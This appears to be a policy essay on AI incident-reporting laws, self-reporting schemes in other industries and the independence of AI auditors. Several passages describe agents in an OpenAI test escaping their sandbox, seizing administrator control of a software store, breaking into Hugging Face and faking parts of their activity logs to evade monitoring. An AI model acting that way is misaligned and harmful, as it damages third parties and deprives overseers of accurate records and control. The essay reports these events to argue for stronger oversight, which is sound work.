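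A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must contribute to the incident in one of several ways, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading its developer's control. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage.

The report can be very short. It must give the date of the incident, a plain description of it, the reasons it qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The developer doesn't have to say when its staff first noticed something wrong. OpenAI left this out when it first told the public about the Hugging Face attack.

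New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it closer to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the two laws now define catastrophic risk the same way and require the same four items in a report. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports and can write more detailed rules.

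In the European Union, Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. A code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets the deadlines. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, the first report is due within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. The developer must then send updates every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The European report must contain much more than the Californian one, including a timeline, the chain of events and the root cause. Developers must also look for incidents in outside sources, such as press reports and research papers.

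The table also includes the FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US Congress.

| | California | New York, from 2027 | European Union | FRONTIER Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must someone suffer harm? | Yes, except in some cases of deception | Probably the same as California | Not for a serious cybersecurity breach | Not for loss of control, stolen weights or some deception |
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days after becoming aware | 72 hours after reasonable belief |
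| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | AI Office and national authorities | Commerce Department, and state attorneys general who opt in |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation per day |

The figures for New York's deadline and penalties come from Braidwood, the chief executive of a company called GLACIS.

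California's maximum penalty of $1 million is unlikely to affect OpenAI's decisions much, since the company took in that amount roughly every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The penalty clause also leaves out developers with annual revenue of $500 million or less, although they have the same duty to report incidents. The European penalty is far larger, because 3% of OpenAI's current revenue of about $50 billion a year would be $1.5 billion. But the Act as passed in 2024 let the European Commission impose such fines only from August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack.

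None of these laws gives the public access to the reports. California exempts them from its public-records law and will publish only an anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027. Victims also have little power to enforce the duty to report. Only the attorney general can seek California's penalty, and New York's law gives private parties no right to sue, according to the insurance publisher IRMI.

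### Why the Hugging Face attack fell below California's threshold

On 10 August 2026 Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. This is mostly because of the words "death or bodily injury" in the law. OpenAI had clearly lost control of its agents, but the agents hadn't hurt anyone. They had stolen code from Hugging Face, not the weights of a frontier model, and nobody has suggested that the damage came close to $1 billion.

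The clause on deception is harder to dismiss, because it doesn't require anyone to suffer harm. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That seems to read the exclusion too broadly, since it covers only tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. METR later found that the agents had also faked parts of their activity logs, which looks a lot like deceiving the developer to get round its monitoring.

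OpenAI could still argue that the deception didn't demonstrate a "materially increased" catastrophic risk. The law doesn't specify how large the increase must be, so it is a matter of judgement, and the developer makes that judgement first. Snow's office may not have considered the faked logs, because he spoke 16 days before METR published its analysis.

OpenAI did notify the European authorities, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the research organisation GovAI. The attack fits much better into the European code's category for serious cybersecurity breaches, which don't have to injure anyone to be serious. Developers have five days to report such a breach, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. However, the notice doesn't prove that OpenAI was required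 to report the attack, since a company may report a doubtful case as a precaution. The Commission also received a report about the German wiki incident, which The Next Web thinks doesn't fit neatly into any of the code's categories.

California's threshold probably made little difference to how soon the state heard about the attack, because OpenAI told the public a day after finding the stolen credentials. It matters more for failures that a developer would prefer to keep quiet. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Because reports are confidential and the threshold is so high, an outsider can't tell whether a lack of public cases means developers behaved well, failed to report incidents or had none that met the definition.

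### The case for a narrow law

California's Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". The legislature wrote the law to deal with catastrophes, and older laws already cover ordinary hacking. The state's attorney general could open an investigation into the Hugging Face attack even though SB 53 didn't require a report.

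A lower threshold might also overwhelm the office with reports. If developers had reported all the tens of thousands of incidents under investigation in September, the few important ones would have been easy to miss. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, a 2025 commentary from a libertarian think tank, argues that rules should follow demonstrated risks rather than hypothetical ones. It also warns that even the present law could become a paperwork exercise, because large developers must send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use even when nothing has changed.

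These are good reasons not to require a report of every failed escape attempt, but weaker reasons to exempt a successful break-in at another company, which was rare enough in July 2026 to make headlines around the world. Reason's argument about demonstrated risks now supports mandatory reporting, because autonomous break-ins are no longer hypothetical. A spokesperson for Governor Gavin Newsom told Mission Local that the state had designed SB 53 to be updated as threats evolved.

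The companies that have to report also helped decide what they must report. KQED says legislators softened SB 53 to overcome industry opposition. In New York and Illinois, Anthropic and OpenAI helped shape the bills before they passed, according to a journalist quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). A company that helps write a definition has the same conflict of interest as one that applies it, although legislators need technical advice and the developers know the most about how models fail.

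OpenAI asked for a stronger law on 22 August. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes its proposal, which would require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. OpenAI meant behaviour that could get a model past another organisation's security and put that organisation's private data at risk. This description closely fits the Hugging Face attack, but it would leave out the German wiki, where the agents had no security controls to bypass. The quoted proposal doesn't mention telling the public what the monitoring finds.

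News reports disagree about how much OpenAI had changed its mind. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) says the company had opposed SB 53. But Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* points out that in its August 2025 letter to Newsom, OpenAI asked for state rules to match federal and international ones and never named SB 53. OpenAI's request to strengthen the law could be sincere and still suit it commercially. The company was already paying for much heavier monitoring, so a legal requirement would mostly add to its competitors' costs.

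### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI wants mandatory reporting to include near misses, as well as incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. These two changes would bring in most of this year's break-ins. They would do little about the conflict of interest, because the developer would still decide what counts as a near miss. The developer would also face more borderline decisions, since it is easier to disagree about what could have happened than about whether someone died.

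Independent investigations of serious incidents would address the conflict directly. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research study the Hugging Face attack, but the researchers agreed not to assess how well the company had investigated the incident or fixed the problem, according to Mission Local. An investigator with legal powers wouldn't need to accept such terms. But part of the conflict would remain if the developer's own report determined whether an incident was serious enough to investigate.

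GovAI also recommends making it easier to identify whose agent did something. This could do more than any of its other recommendations to make it risky for developers to stay silent about their failures. If websites could reliably trace an agent to its developer, which Hugging Face couldn't do, victims could complain to the right company, and regulators could check developers' reports against victims' complaints.

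GovAI also recommends rules on which data developers must preserve. Without such rules, a company could delete in good faith the logs an investigator would need, or keep them only briefly to avoid scrutiny.

The brief proposes a trial of safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports. Safe harbours would reduce what a developer loses by reporting. Under the brief's last recommendation, developers would have to plan repairs, and somebody would check that they had carried them out. This matters because a developer can lose more by making a repair than by reporting the failure. Developers would also share what they had learned with the rest of the industry, which could prevent similar accidents elsewhere but wouldn't make anyone's report more honest.

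### A federal bill and an old federal power

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. As introduced, the bill copies California's list of critical safety incidents almost word for word but drops any mention of death and injury from the items on stolen weights and loss of control. A developer that lost control of a model would have to report it even if nobody was hurt.

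The reporting period would also start earlier under the bill. In California, the 15 days begin when a developer "discovers" an incident, so a company can gain time by taking longer to conclude that one has occurred. The bill would give developers 72 hours from when they learn facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. An earlier draft allowed 15 days, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a blog post about the bill.

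This could have made a difference in July. On 5 July OpenAI's staff found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the company's software store. If that counted as loss of control, OpenAI would have had to report it by 8 July, three days before the agents began breaking into Hugging Face. A 15-day deadline would have expired on 20 July, a week after the break-in ended. An official who read the report on 8 July might not have understood it in time to act, but could have asked why OpenAI had restarted its hacking tests the day before. But the bill doesn't define loss of control, and OpenAI might have argued that a compromised software store on its own network was an ordinary security fault.

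The daily penalty would also discourage hiding a break-in more than a single fine would. In the earlier example, a developer would lose $60 million by reporting a break-in and an average of $20 million by hiding it, given a 10% chance of getting caught. California's maximum fine adds only $100,000 to the average cost of hiding it. If the developer hid the break-in for a year and, when caught, had to pay $1 million for each day, that average cost would rise by $36.5 million to $56.5 million, just short of the $60 million it would lose by reporting. A court could well impose less than the maximum, though.

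As introduced, the bill would have stopped states from imposing their own new incident-reporting obligations. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a sponsor, this clause was aimed at laws such as California's, New York's and Illinois'. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised bill that would leave stricter state laws in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The full text of the revision wasn't available ten days later. In September Obernolte had said he hoped for a committee hearing in November and perhaps a floor vote on a combined package in December, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). If the bill hasn't passed by the time the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The bill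 would also require the largest developers to hire licensed auditors.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can investigate unfair or deceptive business practices in almost any industry, a power much older than any AI law. It confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in a consumer-protection inquiry, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The agency reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents and safeguards, and later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios.

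A subpoena avoids the main weakness of the reporting laws, because the company doesn't get to decide whether an incident is serious enough to report. The FTC can ask for internal messages like those that revealed what Boeing's staff knew. But the agency has to suspect something first, and it began this inquiry in a summer when several break-ins were already public. The inquiry is also about whether companies treated consumers unfairly or misled them, and a developer can stay silent about an internal near miss without making a false promise to a customer. The FTC hasn't established that either company broke the law.

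### How pilots report their own mistakes

Wei and Heim compared nine industries in which failures can kill and found that reporting systems rarely work both for punishing companies and for learning from them. Someone who expects a fine has a reason to leave out the detail that would help others avoid the same mistake. American aviation deals with this by using several separate systems. The FAA alone runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of aviation workers.

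The best-known system, the Aviation Safety Reporting System, began after a crash in December 1974, when a TWA airliner hit a hill while approaching Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's. The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA took over as a neutral recipient of the reports.

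A pilot, air traffic controller or mechanic who makes or sees a mistake sends a report to NASA. The form has a strip with the reporter's name and contact details, which NASA stamps with the date and sends back. NASA's analysts remove anything else that could identify the reporter, put the report in a public database and warn the FAA or others about urgent hazards. The FAA's rules forbid it from using the reports to punish anyone, except when they concern accidents or crimes.

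The immunity is limited. If the FAA learns about a violation in some other way, it can still put the violation on the pilot's record. But it won't suspend the pilot's licence or impose a fine if the pilot can show that they sent a report to NASA within ten days. The violation must also have been unintentional, must not have involved a crime or an accident, and must not follow another violation in the previous five years. A pilot therefore benefits from reporting promptly even when nobody seems to have noticed the mistake.

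NASA receives around 100,000 reports a year, so many people will describe their own mistakes to an agency that can't punish them. But nobody knows how many mistakes happen, so we can't tell what proportion are reported, and no experiment has compared pilots who had immunity with pilots who didn't. Wei and Heim cite a study which estimated that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reached the FAA's databases. Nursing homes, by comparison, reported 57% of serious falls. But pilots have little reason to hide a collision with wildlife, so we would expect them to report it honestly even without immunity.

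The larger difficulty in applying this to AI is that NASA protects individuals, while the AI laws mostly require companies to report. A pilot who reports a near miss usually has little financial stake in the airline's revenue, but a developer's safety team may have to report an event that embarrasses their employer and lowers the value of their own shares. A direct copy of the aviation system would let an engineer send a confidential report to an outside agency without asking the company to agree that an incident had occurred. Whistleblower protection offers some of this protection, but it mainly covers accusations of wrongdoing or serious danger, which most near misses don't involve.

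The AI laws also tend to send reports to people who can punish the developer. New York's new office will both receive reports and enforce parts of the law, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Under the FRONTIER Act, state attorneys general could choose to receive reports and could then sue over violations. California separates the two roles somewhat better. Its emergency office receives the reports and its attorney general enforces the law, but the office can pass reports on to other state agencies. These arrangements make sense if the aim is accountability, but they give a developer little reason to volunteer anything that falls just below the reporting threshold.

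### Companies that reported their own pollution

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) offers a closer comparison. Since 1995, it has offered lower penalties to companies that find and report their own violations. If a company finds a violation through a systematic internal check, reports it within 21 days and corrects it, the EPA drops the part of the fine that reflects how serious the violation was. A company that meets every condition except the systematic check gets a 75% reduction. The discovery must be voluntary, so violations found through measurements the law already required don't qualify. The company must also find the problem before the EPA or anyone else is about to find it.

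In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel compared facilities that had reported their own violations under this policy with others that could have done so. Facilities were more likely to come forward if regulators had recently inspected them or taken other enforcement action against them. They were also more likely to do so in states that gave them immunity from prosecution for the violations they disclosed. Regulators don't choose facilities to inspect at random, so the inspections may explain only part of the difference. Still, the results support the theory that lower penalties bring out more reports when companies also think they might be caught.

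*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that after facilities reported their own violations, regulators inspected them less often than similar facilities that hadn't. The facilities that reported themselves went on to comply better with the law and improved their environmental performance, so the lighter supervision seems to have been reasonable on average. It would have been a mistake if the companies had confessed to minor violations just to avoid inspections.

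In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Short and Toffel also followed industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Plants were more likely to keep their promises to police themselves when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. Plants that promised under an explicit threat of punishment were less likely to follow through, as were plants with a poor record. A safe harbour may therefore work best for companies that already behave fairly well.

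Companies also tend to report their less serious violations. In *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico compared the violations that companies disclosed to the EPA with those the agency found itself. The typical disclosed violation was relatively minor, and more likely to involve missing paperwork than excess pollution. We would expect this if companies report a failure only when the discount on the penalty outweighs the embarrassment. Missing paperwork can still matter, since other people rely on it, but a regulator that judged by the number of disclosures would overestimate how much it was learning.

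### Forgiveness and fear

Critics of safe harbours worry that a developer could skip an expensive safeguard, wait for something to go wrong, and then confess to avoid the fine. To prevent this, the EPA waives the punitive part of the fine but usually still collects whatever the company saved by breaking the law. Under the same rule, a developer that saved $5 million by not monitoring a test and then reported the resulting break-in would still have to pay the $5 million. The EPA also refuses leniency to companies that repeat a violation or cause serious harm. A safe harbour with the same exclusions would probably cover a developer's near misses but not an attack as damaging as the one on Hugging Face.

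Such conditions work only if someone enforces them. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines disclosed through an FAA self-reporting programme that it had missed required inspections for cracks on 46 aircraft. Leniency depended on the airline stopping the violation at once, but an FAA supervisor knowingly let it keep flying some of the aircraft for several more days before inspecting them. The public learned about this only because two FAA inspectors complained, and the airline eventually paid $7.5 million.

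The opposite worry is that heavy penalties lead companies to hide failures. The EPA research doesn't support a simple version of this, because facilities that had recently faced enforcement reported their own violations more often. But environmental inspectors can visit a plant and measure its emissions, so a manager who hides a leak has a real chance of getting caught. An AI developer facing the same penalty can more easily keep quiet about an event recorded only in its own logs, or stop looking for such events.

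A safe harbour from the fines in today's AI laws would change little by itself. Even if California waived its entire $1 million penalty, a developer that fears losing customers would have little more reason to report. Lawsuits and investigations under other laws are a larger legal risk, and Kolt and colleagues proposed protecting developers from legal liability that could arise from taking part in a reporting system. That would give developers a much stronger incentive to report, but if the protection covered claims from victims, a company like Hugging Face could have to bear its own losses. A narrower version could stop plaintiffs from using the report itself as evidence while still letting them sue over the damage. Pilots have a similar arrangement.

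GovAI's proposed trial could test some of this at modest cost. A regulator could offer leniency for near misses reported within 72 hours and see whether reports increased. An increase alone wouldn't show that developers had become more honest, because developers might report only trivial cases, as many companies did with the EPA. The regulator would also need to examine a random sample of each developer's logs, before and after the trial began, and count the serious events the developer had found but not reported.

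## Can an auditor be independent of the company it audits?

Few governments employ many people who can read the logs that a regulator samples. Private auditors might do this work, as they already check company accounts and factory emissions. But in most industries, the company under audit picks and pays the auditor. An auditor who finds too many faults may lose the client, so the auditor has a conflict of interest too.

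### Polluting factories in Gujarat

The best evidence that different rules can make auditors more honest comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in which the researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator to change the audit rules for some factories but not others.

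Since 1996 Gujarat had required its more polluting factories to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured air and water pollution, and sent the regulator a report. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, couldn't audit the same factory for more than three years running, and could lose their certification for a false report. Even so, regulators, auditors and factories all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile factory cost about 40,000. Some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements they reported.

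The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, and about half kept the old system. For the others, the researchers chose the auditor at random and paid a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a common pool. Technicians from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the measurements. In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors for accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings were closest to the technicians' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

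Near the end of the experiment, technicians also made surprise visits to factories under the old system. Auditors there had reported about 85% of readings as within the legal limit, but only 56% of the technicians' readings were. The auditors' readings also clustered just below the limit. For airborne particles, 73% of them fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the technicians' readings. Under the new rules, the gap between the compliance rates found by auditors and technicians shrank from 29 percentage points to about five.

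Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more violations at the factories that hadn't hired them. The improvement therefore didn't depend on finding more honest auditors. This is encouraging, because advisers in the laboratory experiments on company valuations still favoured their client when they were paid a flat fee.

Factories under the new rules also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, or between 0.11 and 0.14 if the most extreme readings are capped. Almost all of the fall came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. More honest reports seem to have changed behaviour only where the regulator was likely to act on them. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a factory's utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases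 just above it.

The researchers had too few factories to test each change separately, so they tested them together. Nobody knows whether independent payment would have worked without the repeat measurements. Duflo and colleagues argue that each change depends on the others. If nobody checks the readings, a factory can bribe an auditor who is paid from a pool. If factories still choose their auditors, auditors benefit from a reputation for leniency even with occasional checks. Some separate evidence suggests the accuracy bonus helped, because the pollution auditors reported jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonus began. But the researchers hadn't randomised the timing, so something else could have caused the jump.

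The repeat measurements would be fairly easy to copy in AI. A second team could rerun a sample of the first team's tests, or reread a sample of the logs it had cleared. Random assignment would be harder because there are fewer organizations to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, while Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on frontier safety evaluation, at a handful of nonprofits and government institutes. An auditor would also need a long time to learn how a developer's systems work, so assignments might have to be long. Duflo and colleagues suggest more than a year in such cases.

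A bigger difference is that an AI developer can mostly decide whom to let in, whereas Gujarat could close a factory that refused an audit. Even so, about 30% of the factories in Gujarat filed no report in a given year.

### Who pays for a credit rating

Credit ratings offer a way to test the effect of payment alone. A rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds, and a better rating lets the borrower pay less interest. Standard & Poor's used to charge investors for its ratings, but in July 1974 it began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Its rival Moody's had made the same change four years earlier. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after Standard & Poor's switched.

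Before Standard & Poor's began charging bond issuers for ratings, it gave lower ratings than Moody's. Afterwards its ratings rose until the two agencies' ratings no longer differed. The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, which cut the interest rate by roughly a tenth of a percentage point and saved an issuer about $51,000 a year in 1974, according to Jiang and colleagues. Ratings rose only for bonds whose issuers the agency had more reason to please, because they probably paid higher fees or had weaker credit.

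A higher rating isn't necessarily less accurate. Moody's was already charging issuers, so the two agencies' eventual agreement doesn't show which level was right. A company that hires an agency may also share confidential information with it, which could make the rating more accurate. Still, it's hard to see why better information would raise ratings only where the conflict of interest was greater.

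Charging investors instead of the company creates a different conflict, because investors also want particular answers. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) reports that participants who rated companies for investors leaned towards their clients' positions, but less so when the rated company had sophisticated investors who might scrutinise the rating. An auditor paid by an insurer or a government would also need someone to check its work.

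### Six days at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI invited two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms in some detail, which is unusual in this industry. The investigators took no fee, in line with METR's policy, but they accepted free use of OpenAI's models for their experiments and estimate that they used about $400,000 worth. Credits can't pay salaries, so they are a milder conflict than a fee, but METR would have needed a lot of money to do the same work without them.

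The researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices instead of the planned two. OpenAI invited them back after they asked how it had assembled the data, and again after they pointed out that the data were incomplete. By the end they had far more material than most outside evaluators get: about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board.

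OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July, and the researchers had seven questions to answer, mostly about what the agents had done and why. The agents' earlier behaviour in training was out of scope, as were OpenAI's own investigation and its plans for repairs. The period included 27 June, when OpenAI's staff let the test continue, but almost all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later, and an investigation of the agents' behaviour was unlikely to reveal much about the staff's decision.

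OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. For example, the researchers' private report to OpenAI quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times, but OpenAI limited the public version to thirty direct quotations. The researchers were free to describe the general scope and terms of their work. They state that, apart from the omissions they mention, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. OpenAI also commented on the draft's emphasis and tone, and the researchers made some changes in response.

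In a footnote, the researchers say that METR relies on good relations with developers and doesn't want to discourage them from sharing bad news. They knew their report might make companies less willing to invite outsiders in after a serious incident. They admit this affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their substantive conclusions. They also praise OpenAI for its openness and call the exercise an excellent precedent.

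METR has a reasonable case. It couldn't have read the transcripts without OpenAI's cooperation, and the report includes findings that a very deferential reviewer might have left out, such as that about 7% of the transcripts contained records the agents had successfully faked. The researchers also chose to disclose the pressure they felt, but readers can't tell which passages would have been harsher without that pressure.

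Brundage and many colleagues, including METR staff, had warned in January that evaluators may feel implicit pressure to avoid findings that could cost them access to future models. Gujarat's auditors could lose a paying client, whereas METR could lose access even if it were paid from a common pool.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has also reviewed parts of the risk report that Anthropic published in August 2026. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact or veto the review but did neither. Its feedback led to minor changes that did not affect the conclusions.

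The reviewers' best guess was that, as of July, Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment low. But they thought the risk was low mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

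Someone who read only the public report would therefore have overestimated Anthropic's monitoring, and still can't check METR's reasons for that judgment. The veto could have influenced the review even though Anthropic never used it, because the reviewers knew about it as they wrote. But a company determined to block embarrassing reviews would hardly have allowed this one.

By the time the review came out on 20 October, Anthropic had announced better terms. Six METR employees now have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can no longer veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents and practices. It can still demand narrow redactions, but METR can publicly object to them as long as it doesn't reveal the withheld information.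 Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers published because they feared leaking trade secrets.

These terms are much stronger than those of the OpenAI investigation, but they apply only to METR. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons, is in the lowest tier and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier will see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they too can challenge.

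Even METR can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of Anthropic's models. Architecture could matter for safety, if Forkast is right that Astra was harder to monitor because of its architecture. A person familiar with past negotiations told Reuters that developers and evaluators often clash over information that is both valuable intellectual property and relevant to a model's risks.

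Anthropic compared the arrangement to banking, where regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. But a bank doesn't choose its inspectors, whereas Anthropic chose METR and could presumably end the arrangement. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that evaluators must be independent of the developer, which rules out owning its shares or taking its funding. This removes the financial stake but doesn't prevent the loyalty that can grow when people share an office for months, which the House committee thought had happened between the Federal Aviation Administration and Boeing.

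METR used its greater access for a second review, which covered the risk that AI will speed up AI research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR again agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. This time METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its own findings depended on the redacted material.

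An evaluator that works with several developers may find it easier to be critical, because no single developer can end its work. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. If one refused to join the next round, its absence would be noticeable. But if all four disliked the results and withdrew, METR would have few other companies to study.

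### How deep an audit goes

An auditor with no financial tie to a company can still learn little if the company decides what the auditor sees. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of audit, which differ mainly in how much the auditor must take on trust.

At the first level, a small team tests a model for a few weeks or months and mostly accepts what the company tells it. This might cost $300,000 to $600,000. The team can find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, but would miss anything the company deliberately hid. The second level takes months and costs perhaps $1 million or more. Auditors repeat some of the company's own tests, read samples of its logs and its records of past incidents, and interview staff in several departments. Such an audit could have looked into why OpenAI's staff let the hacking test continue in June. It should catch carelessness and selective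 reporting, but could still miss a careful fraud.

Audits at the third level would run for years and give auditors the right to examine any system or decision. Audits at the fourth would be thorough enough to catch a company that was trying to deceive its auditors. Audits at these two levels might cost several million dollars a year. In January, Brundage and colleagues considered the third level very difficult and the fourth infeasible. They recommended the first level for all frontier developers and, soon, the second for the most advanced.

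The cost is trivial for companies that take in billions of dollars a quarter. The weakness is that the ban on developers paying their own auditors starts only at the third level. At the second, Brundage and colleagues would rely on milder rules, such as a waiting period before people move between a developer and its auditor, and limits on the share of an auditor's income that comes from one client. In financial auditing, regulators often start to worry when a single client provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. There are so few frontier developers that one could easily provide a larger share of an AI auditor's fees.

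One proposal is that if a company withholds information without a good reason, the auditor should assume the worst and say so publicly, as financial auditors can. This could make it harder for companies to refuse access, because outsiders often fail to treat silence as bad news, and a published warning would be harder to overlook.

### Who chooses, pays and publishes

The main proposals for AI audits divide these powers differently. The table sets them beside METR's two arrangements.

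| | Who chooses the auditor? | Who pays? | Who grants access? | Who decides what to publish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | OpenAI | METR, with free credits from OpenAI | OpenAI | METR, after OpenAI's redactions |
| METR at Anthropic since October | Anthropic | METR | Anthropic | METR, after narrow redactions |
| Licensed verifiers | Usually the developer, from a licensed list | Usually the developer | The developer, under a legal duty in the FRONTIER Act | The verifier would report to federal overseers under that bill |
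| Pooled fund | The fund | The fund | The developer, unless a law requires it | Not settled |
| Mandatory insurance | The insurer, which the developer chooses | The developer, through its premiums | The developer, in return for cover | The insurer, which has little reason to publish |
| Government testers | The government | Taxpayers | The developer, under voluntary agreements | The government, usually sparingly |
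| White House Accord | The developer | The developer | The developer | Not settled |

The developer still grants the auditor access under almost every scheme in the table. Only a legal power to enter and inspect would change that, and governments could add one to any of these schemes.

### Licensed verifiers

Under the most popular proposal, the government would decide how safe AI systems must be and license private bodies to check them. These independent verification organisations would compete for developers' business. Supporters say that governments understand the technology less well than developers do and that fixed rules soon go out of date, while private verifiers can keep up. The licensed auditors in the FRONTIER Act would be such verifiers, and Connecticut passed a law this spring setting up a pilot with up to five verifiers. A verifier's certificate would help a company defend itself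 in court but would not protect it completely.

The AI Frontiers essay *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would typically choose and pay their verifiers under these schemes. Evidence from Gujarat supports this objection, because official certification did little to keep auditors honest there.

The conflict gets worse if a certificate also protects a developer from lawsuits, because a lenient verifier then has something more valuable to sell. California's SB 813, which failed this session, would have offered this protection. Connecticut's version is weaker, so it worsens the conflict less but also gives companies less reason to volunteer for verification.

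In *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, Fathom, a nonprofit that wrote model legislation for independent verification, says it wants verification to be compulsory for catastrophic risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control, and voluntary for ordinary harm to people and property. It concedes that a competitive market suits the voluntary part better than the compulsory one, and leaves open whether there should be a single verifier. A single verifier would prevent developers from shopping around for a lenient one, but it would have no competitor to expose its mistakes and might grow as close to the developers as any regulator.

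Companies are also trying to shape the rules for their own audits. Anthropic's version of the FRONTIER Act leaked this autumn. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged it stronger than the original in some ways and weaker in others.

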